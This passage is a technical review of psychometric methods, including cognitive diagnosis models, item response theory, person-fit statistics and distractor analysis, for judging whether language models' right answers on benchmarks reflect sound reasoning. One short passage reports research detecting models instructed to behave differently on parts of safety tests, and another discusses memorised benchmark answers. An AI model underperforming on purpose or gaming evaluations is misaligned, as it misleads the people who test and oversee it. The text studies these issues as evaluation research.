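The example also assumes that c and g are known. Usually a researcher must estimate them from the same answers, and three items are too few for that. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) applies conditions from Gu and Xu (2019). Each skill needs at least three items, including at least one that requires only that skill. The columns of the table must also still differ from one another after one single-skill item is removed for each skill. The fraction example has too few items because each skill appears in only two.

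### What counts as a guess

The name "guessing parameter" is misleading. It covers every right answer from a solver who appears to lack a required skill, whatever the reason.

Some of those answers are flawed successes, reached by luck, recall or a wrong rule. (Some diagnosis models include wrong rules explicitly, which requires a list of the rules to look for.)

Other apparent guesses are sound answers that look suspicious because the Q-matrix is wrong. If it lists a skill that an item doesn't need, anyone who answers correctly without that skill counts as guessing. Omitting a skill from one item can also make correct answers to another look like guesses. Suppose a question listed only under reducing fractions also requires long division. A pupil who can reduce fractions but can't do long division gets it wrong, and this counts as evidence that the pupil can't reduce fractions. When the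 same pupil then correctly reduces another fraction, that answer looks like a guess.

The solver may also have used another valid method. The fraction problem 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 comes from a set of test items that researchers have used for decades. Zhang, Jin and Xue took their reference Q-matrix for these items from earlier work, and it assumes that every pupil separates whole numbers from fractions and borrows where necessary. But a pupil can also turn both numbers into improper fractions, giving 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12 = 1 3/4, without borrowing. DINA would treat this pupil's right answer as a guess.

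In 2008 de la Torre and Douglas published a version of DINA that deals with this problem. It gives an item a separate row of required skills for each valid strategy. The ideal response is 1 if the solver has all the skills for at least one strategy:

η = the largest of η₁, η₂, …, one for each strategy

DINO can also represent alternatives. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for items that can be solved with several strategies, but warns that it may overestimate ability. DINO can only represent alternatives between single skills, while the multiple-strategy model can represent alternatives between combinations of skills, such as "reducing and borrowing, or reducing and converting".

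Suppose that all the pupils in the example can convert to improper fractions. A pupil who can reduce but not borrow then has a valid way to solve the combined question, and the probability that such a pupil answers right, wrong, right rises from 0.144 to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The pupil's answers are the same, but with this method counted as valid, the chance that the right answer came without the skills for any valid method drops from 69% to about 5%.

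Someone has to list the strategies in advance, which is hard for competition mathematics because solvers often find methods that the problem setter didn't think of. Each added strategy also makes it easier to mistake a right answer reached by flawed reasoning for a sound one. For example, a pupil who could have converted to improper fractions may still have guessed the answer.

DINA can also miss flawed successes altogether, because it detects only inconsistency between items. If a test contained only the four fractions that can be simplified correctly by crossing out digits, DINA would classify a pupil who used that method as having the skill of simplifying. It would make the same mistake with a language model that had memorized the answers to every benchmark question on a topic.

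### A fit to 2,765 language models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to answers on Level 5, the hardest level of MATH. They started with 4,491 language models and 1,324 problems, and removed any model or problem with under 5% correct. This left 2,765 models, 903 problems and 28 skills. Those skills allow about 268 million possible profiles, too many to sum over as in the fraction example, so their method estimates one profile for each model directly. In simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 items and the harder of two settings for c and g, it recovered about 98% of the individual skill entries but only about 60% of complete profiles.

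On the real data, the average g was 0.15 and the average c was 0.53. A language model with all the listed skills therefore still got the problem wrong nearly half the time, which is a weak sense of "mastery". Overall, 26% of answers were right. If every problem had the average c and g, the share p of cases in which a language model had the required skills would satisfy

0.53p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.26

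This gives p = 0.29. Right answers given without the skills would then make up 0.71 × 0.15, or 10.7%, of all answers and about 41% of the right ones. This is a rough estimate, because c and g vary between problems. The paper also doesn't make clear whether 0.53 is the average of c or of the slip rate, but treating it as the slip rate only changes the 41% to 38%.

Few of these answers can be lucky guesses, because the problems are open-ended. Models could have memorized some of the answers, since MATH has been public since 2021. But many might arise because DINA treats each skill as either present or absent, while a language model may be able to solve the easier problems on a topic but not the harder ones. If DINA classifies that model as having the skill, it counts the failures on hard problems as slips. Otherwise, it counts the correct answers on easy problems as guesses, even when the reasoning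 was sound.

### Skills from clustered text

How the Q-matrix was built is another reason to be careful. Liu and colleagues used a language model to turn the text of each question and its reference solution into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They used these numbers to group the problems into 28 clusters, treated each cluster as one skill, and had Gemini 3 Pro suggest what the skill was. Each problem therefore started with exactly one skill, but the fitting procedure could add or remove skills if this better explained the right and wrong answers.

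Problems with similar wording can require different reasoning. "Simplify 16/64" and "simplify 16/65" would almost certainly fall into the same cluster, though crossing out the sixes gives the right answer only for the first. Including a reference solution helps, but makes the clusters depend on the method used in that solution.

The revisions based on answers also caused problems. One question asks for the smallest x at which √((x − 3)² − (x − 8)²) is defined. A solver can expand the brackets to get 10x − 55 ≥ 0, so x = 11/2, or notice that x must be at least as close to 8 as to 3, which gives the midpoint. The fit added a skill called "Game Theory with Integers" to this problem, which the paper attributes to the reasoning about distance in the second solution. But DINA requires every listed skill, so a language model that soundly expands the brackets would count as having guessed if the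 fit had marked it as lacking "Game Theory with Integers".

The fit added the same skill to a question about the sum of the odd integers between 500 and 700. The paper's appendix describes this addition as noise, along with two of the skills added to another problem. DINA treats these entries as requirements like any other.

Having language models label their own steps doesn't fully solve this. Zhang, Jin and Xue asked four models to solve fraction problems and tag each step with the skill it used, then built a Q-matrix from the tags. On 11 real test items, this matrix matched the reference matrix on 81% of entries on average, compared with 88% when they asked the models for the matrix directly. The tags also didn't reliably indicate whether a model had answered correctly. On ten variations of 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, GPT-4o mini tagged all four required skills in eight but got only five right.

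### Related language models as test takers

A fit like this treats the test takers as independent once it has accounted for their skills. That may be reasonable for pupils from different schools, but many of the 2,765 language models are modified versions of far fewer base models, such as those in the Qwen and LLaMA families. Versions of the same base model share most of their training, and probably many wrong rules and remembered answers.

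Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how much this kind of clustering reduces the information in a sample. If N test takers come in groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 2,765 language models came equally from 50 base models, about 55 from each, and results on an item had a correlation of 0.3 between models with the same base, after accounting for skills. The 2,765 models would then provide about as much information as 160 independent test takers. The 50 and the 0.3 are invented for illustration, but even a modest correlation matters when the groups are large.

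Shared memorization could also change which skills the model fit infers. If a hundred descendants of one base model have memorized the same ten answers, those ten problems will appear related, and the fit can assign them a shared skill. Liu and colleagues used their record of each model's base to compare families, but their likelihood multiplies the probabilities for all models as if the models were unrelated. A simple check would be to refit DINA with one model per base and see whether the skills and guessing rates change.

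Selection may also have distorted the family averages. Models based on LLaMA-2 got 28.5% right, compared with 12.1% for those based on its successor, LLaMA-3. The 5% cut-off may partly explain this gap. If it excluded most LLaMA-2 models, only unusually strong ones would remain, perhaps including some trained on similar problems.

### What a profile adds to a score

Liu and colleagues ranked the language models by their average mastery across the 28 skills and by plain accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. They take this as support for the mastery estimates, but it also means average mastery adds very little information beyond accuracy. Skill profiles could still be useful if two models with the same average have different strengths. To show this, researchers need to predict new answers better from the profiles than from overall ability.

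The largest study, *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tests this with 3,811 language models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills for each item, and the researchers clustered the lists into 100 skills. They trained a neural network instead of using DINA, and constrained it so that more of any skill can never lower the predicted chance of success.

The measure of prediction was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar items, an item response theory model with one ability score per language model reached 0.86, and the 100-skill model reached 0.82. The comparison favours the single-score model because it learned each item's difficulty from the answers, while the 100-skill model had to estimate difficulty from the item's text.

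The profiles did better at choosing which language model should answer each new question. The chosen models were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model and 61.1% for choosing by a single ability score, so the profiles contain information beyond overall ability. The gains over the single score were largest on two of the five benchmarks, IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about stories). Some of the benefit may therefore come from broad differences between types of task, which separate scores for each benchmark would also reveal.

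Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied 41 language models on three mathematics benchmarks, using 35 abilities that ranged from topics such as algebra to processes such as multi-step problem solving. Their ability estimates predicted answers to unseen items with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks, compared with 0.50 for overall accuracy or a single ability score. But those two baselines could hardly have scored otherwise, because they treated all unseen items as equally difficult and so gave each language model the same predicted chance on every item. A fairer baseline would predict each item from how often all the language models succeed on items labelled with the same abilities. If this baseline did as well, the individual ability profiles would add nothing to the predictions.

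Their test of validity has a similar weakness, because they compared each ability estimate with accuracy on the same items that had produced it. The comparison across benchmarks is better evidence. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for all three pairs of benchmarks. These correlations could still partly reflect general strength, since a language model that is good at mathematics will tend to do well on most of the 35 abilities in every benchmark.

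### When mastery and accuracy disagree

In two smaller studies, the profiles differed more from total scores, which is not clearly an improvement. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote 210 questions on 70 accounting and finance concepts, three per concept, and gave them to 30 language models. Their framework, FinCDM, breaks the tables of answers and concepts into shared hidden factors to estimate how well each model knows each concept. GLM4 mastered the most concepts, 40 of 70, with 63% accuracy, while one version of Doubao mastered only 34 with 84% accuracy.

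The figure for GLM4 is doubtful. Its accuracy of 63% is about 132 right answers out of 210. If it had answered all three questions correctly on 40 concepts, that would account for 120 of them, leaving only 12 right answers to the other 90 questions. It seems more likely that the method credited GLM4 with some concepts on which it had made mistakes. Kuang and colleagues report that their factors reproduced 94% of the observed answers, but a match that close would include any lucky answers too.

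Zheng and colleagues gave 41 language models 2,809 medical questions covering 22 fields. For each model, they used a method that finds the skill profile whose expected answers are closest to the actual ones. The number of fields mastered had a correlation of 0.69 with the total score. The method rated all 41 models as having mastered cardiology, including one with only half a billion parameters. It rated none as having mastered liver disorders, including OpenAI's o1, which got 91% of all the questions right. These uniform results may be due to the method or its cut-offs. The published counts for each field also add up to only 2,856, so at least 98% of the questions must each belong to a single field. Those questions have no combination of skills to separate, so a simple table of accuracy by field would probably be more informative.

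### The missing comparison with the working

To test whether any of these methods can detect right answers reached by flawed reasoning, researchers would need to read the working behind correct answers that the model seemed to lack the skills to reach. None of the five studies reports this check among its main results.

| Study | Language models | Items | Skills | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
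| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Skills listed for every item; six wrong answers |
| Zheng and colleagues | 41 | 2,809 | 22 | Field assigned to each item |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Names of skills; skills listed for selected items |
| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | 41 | Three benchmarks | 35 | List of abilities; a 10% sample of the links to items |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | 780 pairings of a skill with a question |

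Kuang and colleagues came closest, asking five experts to review six questions that Claude 3.5 had answered incorrectly. The questions covered two concepts that the model lacked according to FinCDM, and the experts mostly agreed on which concepts each question tested. But because all six answers were wrong, counting wrong answers would have revealed the same weakness, and the exercise provides no evidence about right answers. The language models were also limited to 64 tokens (word fragments) per response, which left little room to show their working.

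Arda and colleagues' annotators accepted 84% of the question-skill pairings they saw. They judged whether a question needed a skill the Q-matrix already listed, so they could not discover skills it had left out.

Of the five, only Liu and colleagues estimate a guessing parameter. The neural networks and the hidden factors have no such parameter, although a right answer with a low predicted probability might still be worth checking, which is the idea behind person-fit statistics. DINA makes a more specific prediction that experts could test. If 100 right answers each have a 69% chance, according to DINA, of having come without the required skills, and "guess" really means flawed success, experts should find flawed reasoning in about 69 of them. If they find it in only 20, most of the apparent guesses came from sound reasoning that the Q-matrix doesn't allow for. The experts should also read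 some right answers that DINA rates as unlikely to be guesses, without being told which answers these are, because they may include remembered answers and answers from wrong rules that worked every time.

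## Answer patterns that do not fit a model's ability

Unlike cognitive diagnosis, item response theory doesn't need a table of the skills that each item requires. It gives each solver an ability score and each item a difficulty score, and a right answer is suspicious when the item is far too hard for the solver. For example, if a pupil can simplify 16/64 but not 2/4, a tester might wonder how the pupil simplified 16/64. One such answer is weak evidence, so testers use person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a solver's whole pattern of answers is.

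### Ability, difficulty and guessing

The two-parameter formula gives the chance that a solver of ability θ answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty b is the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a solver whose ability is one unit above b, the chance is 73% if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. Researchers estimate a, b and each solver's ability from a table of right and wrong answers. An item therefore counts as hard only because solvers tended to get it wrong, regardless of its content.

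Under this formula, a very weak solver almost never gets a hard item right, even by guessing. A three-parameter version corrects this with a floor, g:

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor doesn't always improve the fit. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the formulas on 53 sets of answers by language models, and the floor improved the fit in 43. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that the floor improved the fit on only one of eight safety benchmarks, and on none by a stricter criterion. The models wrote free-text responses to those benchmarks, so they had no options to guess between.

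### Measuring how odd a pattern is

Suppose a solver has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of answering four items correctly, and gets two of them right. If it gets the two easiest right, the probability of the whole pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45. If it gets the two hardest right, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.0006. The raw score is two out of four in both cases, and if the items all have the same discrimination, the estimated ability is also the same.

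The standardised log-likelihood, l_z, expresses this difference on a common scale. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes it as one of the most popular person-fit statistics. It starts from the logarithm of the pattern's probability, where X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

ℓ = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

The average value of X is P, so replacing X with P gives the expected value of ℓ. Subtracting that from ℓ leaves

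ℓ − E(ℓ) = Σ (X − P)w, where w = ln(P / (1 − P))

The variance of X is P(1 − P), and the formula assumes that answers are independent once ability is known. The variance of the sum is therefore Σ w²P(1 − P), and dividing by its square root gives

l_z = Σ (X − P)w / √(Σ w²P(1 − P))

For the four items, the terms (X − P)w are:

| Chance of a right answer | Term if right | Term if wrong |
|---|---|---|
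| 0.9 | +0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.8 | +0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.59 | +0.25 |
| 0.1 | −1.98 | +0.22 |

The square root is 1.152. Getting only the easy items right gives 0.97/1.152, or about +0.8, and getting only the hard items right gives −5.66/1.152, or about −4.9.

More than half of that −4.9 comes from the easy items that the solver missed. The statistic is much less sensitive to a single right answer reached by flawed reasoning. A solver who gets both easy items right and then guesses the hardest one correctly scores about −1.1. This solver would not be flagged at the common cut-off of −1.645, which would flag 5% of ordinary test takers if the statistic followed a normal distribution. With a guessing floor of 0.25, the same pattern scores almost exactly zero.

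The normal distribution is inaccurate for such a short test. It implies that a score of −4.9 or lower has a chance of about one in two million, but the true chance here is one in 1,667. Even on longer tests, the tester has to estimate ability from the same answers. Sinharay explains that this makes l_z vary less than the normal distribution implies, so the usual cut-offs flag too few people. A corrected version, l_z*, accounts for this. But neither version can detect unusual answer patterns on a test where all items have the same difficulty and discrimination, because every pattern with the same total is then equally likely.

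A low score also doesn't show what caused it. According to *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*, a low score on a mathematics test could come from guessing, cheating or a different approach to the questions. A different approach may still be sound.

### Weak models and very hard medical questions

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 language models multiple-choice medical questions on eleven topics and calculated a person-fit statistic for each model on each topic. Misfit appeared at every level of ability but was more common among weak models. When a weak model correctly answered at least three very hard questions on a topic, its statistic usually fell below −1.96, the researchers' cut-off for misfit. Very hard questions were those that fewer than 20% of models got right.

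The paper's appendix rightly warns that accuracy would treat these hits as genuine competence. But their link with misfit is partly built in, because right answers to hard questions help lower the statistic. The researchers also used the two-parameter formula, which has no guessing floor. On a question with four options, a success rate under 20% is worse than chance, so a weak model that guessed at random would do better than most others on such questions. It would get three out of twelve right on average, while the formula might predict almost none.

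The misfit could also come from wrong answers to easy questions. One small model got about 10% of the easy questions right and 14% of the medium ones. Badly formatted answers counted as errors, so some of its failures may reflect formatting more than medical knowledge. The appendix attributes the misfit among weak models to sensitivity to question format, but the main text does not settle the cause of any one model's pattern. The prompt required a single letter with no explanation, so there was no reasoning for an expert to check.

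Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied 192 models and 5,255 safety items. They found that misfit usually revealed models instructed to behave differently on part of a test, but often did not reveal models instructed to behave differently throughout. A flawed procedure that affects every item about equally would probably be hard to detect for the same reason, since it would look like a different level of ability.

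### Misfit caused by a wrong answer key

Sometimes a pattern looks odd because an item's answer key is wrong and sound solvers lose the mark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such items in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions. They added a ceiling, d, to the formula:

P = g + (d − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

They fitted each item twice. With d = 1, the chance of matching the key rises towards certainty as ability increases, and with d = 0 it falls towards zero. They flagged the item if the second version fitted better, because this meant that stronger models were less likely to match the key.

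Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong answer key. Among all 874 flagged items, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. For one question about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred answer was that women are expected to lead meetings. GPT-5.4 judged the items after reading arguments from strong models on both sides, so an error shared by strong models could have affected both the flags and the check.

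The method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked carefully. Land and Bikel treated those answer keys as correct and suggest that weak models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. An incorrect answer key can produce the same pattern, so the two cannot be told apart by looking only at which answers were marked right or wrong.

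Wrong answer keys can still help detect recall, because a model that has memorised them will give answers that sound reasoning would not lead to. On benchmarks of preferred responses, one reward model (a model trained to score responses by how much people would like them) agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with contamination or tuning to the benchmark. But the model might also share the biases that led labellers to produce the bad keys, such as favouring a certain style.

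### Items that are easier for some models

Person-fit statistics look for unusual solvers. Testers also look for items that are easier for one group than for another group of equal ability, which they call differential item functioning. A common test adds a group term to the log-odds of a right answer:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G

G is 1 for solvers in one group and 0 for those in the other. If β₂ is not zero, the item favours one group even after accounting for ability. A difference in the groups' average scores does not show this, since one group may be more able. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this idea to a safety benchmark. If the benchmark measures only a tendency to refuse harmful requests, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass an item, whichever company built them.

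Such differences are common and can have ordinary causes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that 32% of items in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, differed significantly in difficulty between English and other languages. The share was 21% for Spanish and 69% for Swahili. Translation quality, or models' weaker grasp of a language, could explain much of this, even if the models reason the same way in each language.

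Contamination should also produce differential functioning, because an item is easier for models that have memorised it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried to group models by whether their training data could have included each benchmark. This failed because the models too old to have seen a benchmark were few and weak. On GSM8K, the sign of the estimated effect depended on how they averaged the items. They instead compared each model's accuracy on the original items with its accuracy on reworded versions.

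The method was tested on versions of a Llama 2 model that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. On average, these versions scored 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on reworded items, after subtracting the same gap for the untouched model. Versions trained only on legitimate practice material showed no advantage, though there were only two of them. The subtraction matters because rewording can make items harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, even the untouched models did about 21 points worse on the reworded items.

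Xiao and Cheng then compared 47 public models on 3,691 items from four benchmarks. The models' rankings on the original and reworded items correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an unusual advantage on the original items over both the reworded and newly written ones. The largest advantage was 16 points over the reworded items, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

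The paper concludes that contamination is largely uniform, raising all models' scores without much effect on their rankings. The results support the claim about rankings better than the claim about scores, because the researchers measured each public model's advantage relative to the median model, which removes any advantage that all the models share. The data are therefore compatible with either widespread memorisation or very little. The models are also old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the findings may not apply to current ones.

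### Mapping models and items

Both methods so far need some idea of what to look for, either a departure from the order of difficulty or a difference between known groups. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, let the groups emerge from the answers. They placed 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, on a two-dimensional map, using the formula

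ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β − distance between model and item

Here β is how easy the item is. A model has a better chance on items near it than its ability alone would suggest.

On several tasks, items whose correct answer was "Yes" gathered in one part of the map and "No" items in another. One of these, Web of Lies, asks whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. They scored 49% and 51% respectively. Each presumably gave the same answer every time, though the records include only whether each answer was right. A third model, calme, got about 92% right in both groups.

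BgGPT very probably reached its 122 right answers by flawed reasoning, yet l_z might not detect this. If the "Yes" and "No" items were equally hard, its pattern of answers would be as likely as any other with 122 right. The map reveals the problem because other models had similar preferences and the researchers could compare the clusters with the answer key.

The map is less useful for correcting scores. Luo, Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers, then removed that amount. Of two models whose totals differed by only 14 items, one fell from 396th place to 814th and the other rose from 344th to 97th. But in a separate test on 18 models, fitting a similar adjustment for option labels lowered the ranking's correlation with one based on the text of the options from 0.98 to 0.90. Removing an apparent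 bias may therefore also remove some real ability from the scores.

### A wrong rule that most models share

None of these methods works well when most models make the same mistake. Suppose a test contains some fractions like 16/64 and others like 16/65, and most models simplify by crossing out the shared digit. The fit will rate fractions like 16/64 as easy and those like 16/65 as hard. A model that crosses out digits then gets the easy items right and the hard ones wrong, which is the pattern that scored +0.8 in the worked example. The few models that divide properly get everything right, so the fit rates their ability as high. No one could tell from the person-fit scores that the other models' right answers were unsound.

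If only a few models crossed out digits, 16/65 would count as easy, and a model that missed it while solving much harder items would look odd. Misfit therefore depends on how rare a procedure is among the models tested, as well as on what the procedure does. Shared memorization hides misfit just as a shared rule does, because an answer that every model remembers only makes the item look easier. Both problems are more likely when the models are related. Land and Bikel excluded models whose answers were too similar, but say that the rest were still not independent.

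Rarer mistakes can distort the estimates too. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, point out that testers usually estimate item difficulty from data that include the unusual test takers, and that detection tends to get worse as these become more common. Their solution is to fit two groups at once, one answering normally and one answering in a specified unusual way. For each person,

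odds of the unusual group = prior odds × (probability of the pattern in the unusual group / its probability in the normal group)

Braeken and van Laar designed this for people who answer surveys at random, but a tester could replace random answering with a specific wrong rule. Suppose 20% of models follow the rule of crossing out digits, and each of their answers has a 95% chance of matching the rule's prediction. If the rule solves only the two easy items in the worked example, a model that uses it has a 0.95⁴, or 0.81, probability of getting just those two right, compared with 0.45 for a normal model. Seeing this pattern raises the probability that a model uses the rule from 20% to 31%, even though l_z shows no misfit.

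To do this, the tester must already suspect a particular rule. Tables that only mark answers right or wrong offer little help in finding one, because they leave out what the wrong answers were. If a model simplifies 16/65 to 1/5, the answer suggests that it cancelled the 6s, which is a much stronger hint than the zero in the table.

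## What the choice of wrong options reveals

Multiple-choice tests can collect revealing wrong answers, such as 1/5 as a simplification of 16/65, from thousands of test takers if the wrong options match mistakes people make. For example, the question "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" might offer the correct answer, 5/6, alongside 2/5, 2/6 and 1/6. A pupil who adds the numerators and adds the denominators gets 2/5. One who finds the common denominator but leaves the numerators unchanged gets 2/6, and one who multiplies the fractions gets 1/6.

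Adding the numerators and adding the denominators never gives the right sum of two positive fractions, because the result lies between the two fractions and the sum is larger than both. But this method can still lead to a right answer. A pupil who thinks 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5 will correctly say that the sum is more than 1/3. If a multiple-choice question asks for the sum but doesn't offer 2/5, this pupil has to pick another option, which may be the correct one, 5/6. Including 2/5 turns some of these lucky answers into wrong ones that a tester can interpret.

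### Who chooses each option

Classical distractor analysis needs little more than counting. The tester ranks the test takers by total score, divides them into groups and works out what share of each group chose each option. These figures are invented, but a good item would give a similar table:

| Option | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 (right) | 30% | 55% | 85% |
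| 2/5 | 45% | 30% | 8% |
| 2/6 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 1/6 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The tester also calculates the correlation between choosing an option and total score:

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

The correlation between choosing an option and total test score is r = √(p(1 − p)) × (M₁ − M₀)/s, where p is the share of test takers who chose the option, M₁ is their average score, M₀ is everyone else's average, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. If the 28% of pupils who chose the answer 2/5 averaged 11 points, the rest averaged 16, and s is 5, then r is −0.45. The correlation should be positive for the right answer and negative for each wrong option. Testers often leave the item itself out of the total, because including it would inflate the correlation for the right answer.

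When a distractor attracts strong test takers, the item may be flawed. As in Land and Bikel's audit of benchmarks, the answer key may be wrong or the question may mislead stronger test takers. The distractor may also be correct, as 10/12 would be here. Someone has to read the item to find out which explanation applies.

### A curve for each option

In 1972 Bock replaced the groups with a smooth curve for each option. His nominal response model gives the probability that a solver of ability θ chooses option k:

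P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ exp(a_j θ + c_j)

The sum runs over all the options. The intercept c_k sets how attractive the option is to a solver of average ability (θ = 0), and the slope a_k sets how its appeal changes with ability relative to the others. For any two options,

ln(P(k) / P(j)) = (a_k − a_j)θ + (c_k − c_j)

Suppose 2/5 has a slope of −0.5 and an intercept of 0.6, while 2/6 has a slope of 0 and an intercept of −0.4. A weak solver with θ = −2 is about 7.4 times as likely to choose 2/5 as 2/6, while a strong solver with θ = 2 is equally likely to choose either. The two wrong answers therefore suggest different levels of ability, even though both score zero.

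In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the first use of this model on language models, with 189 of them and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They recorded the probability that each language model gave to every option, rather than just its chosen answer. They also added terms for how sharply a language model concentrates its probability, which answer positions it favours, and how it guesses when an item is too hard. Knowing which distractor a language model preferred gave roughly twice as much information about its ability as knowing only whether it was right. Ability estimates based only on wrong answers had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those based on all the data.

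That is good evidence that models' errors are not random, but much weaker evidence of how the models reason, because the formula has a single ability score. The distractor a model picks can indicate that the model is weak without indicating which rule it followed. Right and wrong marks alone also did slightly better than the wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.98.

### Linking options to missing skills

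The multiple-choice DINA model, which de la Torre published in 2009, comes closer to a diagnosis. Ordinary DINA only separates solvers who have every required skill from those who don't. The multiple-choice version also lists skills for individual wrong options, so an item can separate several groups. Chiu, Köhn and Wang explain in *Plausible and Proper Multiple-Choice Items for Diagnostic Classification* that marking answers only as right or wrong discards this extra information.

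For 1/2 + 1/3, a tester could list three skills: adding the tops, finding a common denominator, and converting the tops to match it.

| Skills | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| All three | 5/6 |
| Adding and common denominator, but not converting | 2/6 |
| Adding, but not common denominator | 2/5 |
| Not adding | No clear favourite |

The model then estimates the probability of each option for each group, with each group's probabilities summing to one. Suppose the four groups are equally common and, in the order of the table, choose 2/5 with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.25. A pupil who chooses 2/5 then belongs to the third group with probability 0.8/1.15, or 70%. Suppose also that the groups answer correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25. If the tester knew only that the pupil's answer was wrong, the probability that the pupil belonged to the third group would be 34%.

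A pupil can lack a skill without following a wrong rule. For example, a pupil who can't find a common denominator might add the denominators, but might also give up. Elbulok therefore adapted the model to measure misconceptions and skills together, using tests designed for that purpose.

### Models' mistakes and students' mistakes

If models picked up wrong rules from human writing, they might choose the same wrong options as students. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested this on 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. The subjects ranged from mathematics and biology to reading comprehension. They tested Qwen and LLaMA models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

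When the models chose between lettered options, the probabilities they gave to the wrong options correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with the shares of students who chose them. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three wrong options. When the researchers instead scored each option's text separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.18, and the models picked the students' most common wrong answer in 39% to 44% of errors.

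Model size made little difference to how often models chose the students' most common wrong answer. The smallest Qwen model did so in 52% of its 1,781 errors, and the largest in 59% of its 435. These percentages cover different sets of questions, though, because the largest model got far fewer wrong.

Later studies have examined related questions but have not repeated this one exactly. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that when models played students of different abilities in mathematics, the most popular wrong answer among the simulated students matched that of real students on only about 31% to 47% of items. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which distractor students would choose most often. The models' accuracy reached 47.9%, compared with 35.8% for random guessing. Predicting a mistake and making it are different tasks,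 so neither result contradicts the earlier one, but both suggest that the resemblance is modest.

What a model's errors reveal may also depend on who wrote the wrong options, or distractors. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors written by different language models resembled one another but not those written by people. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning, each of 896 questions had one distractor written by a human expert and two by a language model. The human-written distractors drew 22% of the errors made by 17 models, compared with 33% under an even split. A benchmark with machine-written distractors may therefore mislead models more often but reveal less about familiar human misconceptions.

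### Different models, the same wrong answer

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar sizes.

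Random choice is a weak baseline because some distractors are more tempting than others. If every model chose independently but gave the most tempting distractor 75% of its wrong answers, and the other two 12.5% each, two wrong models would agree with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%. That is almost the observed figure, even though the calculation assumes no shared training or shared rule. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement among strong models, since two models that both find the true answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong.

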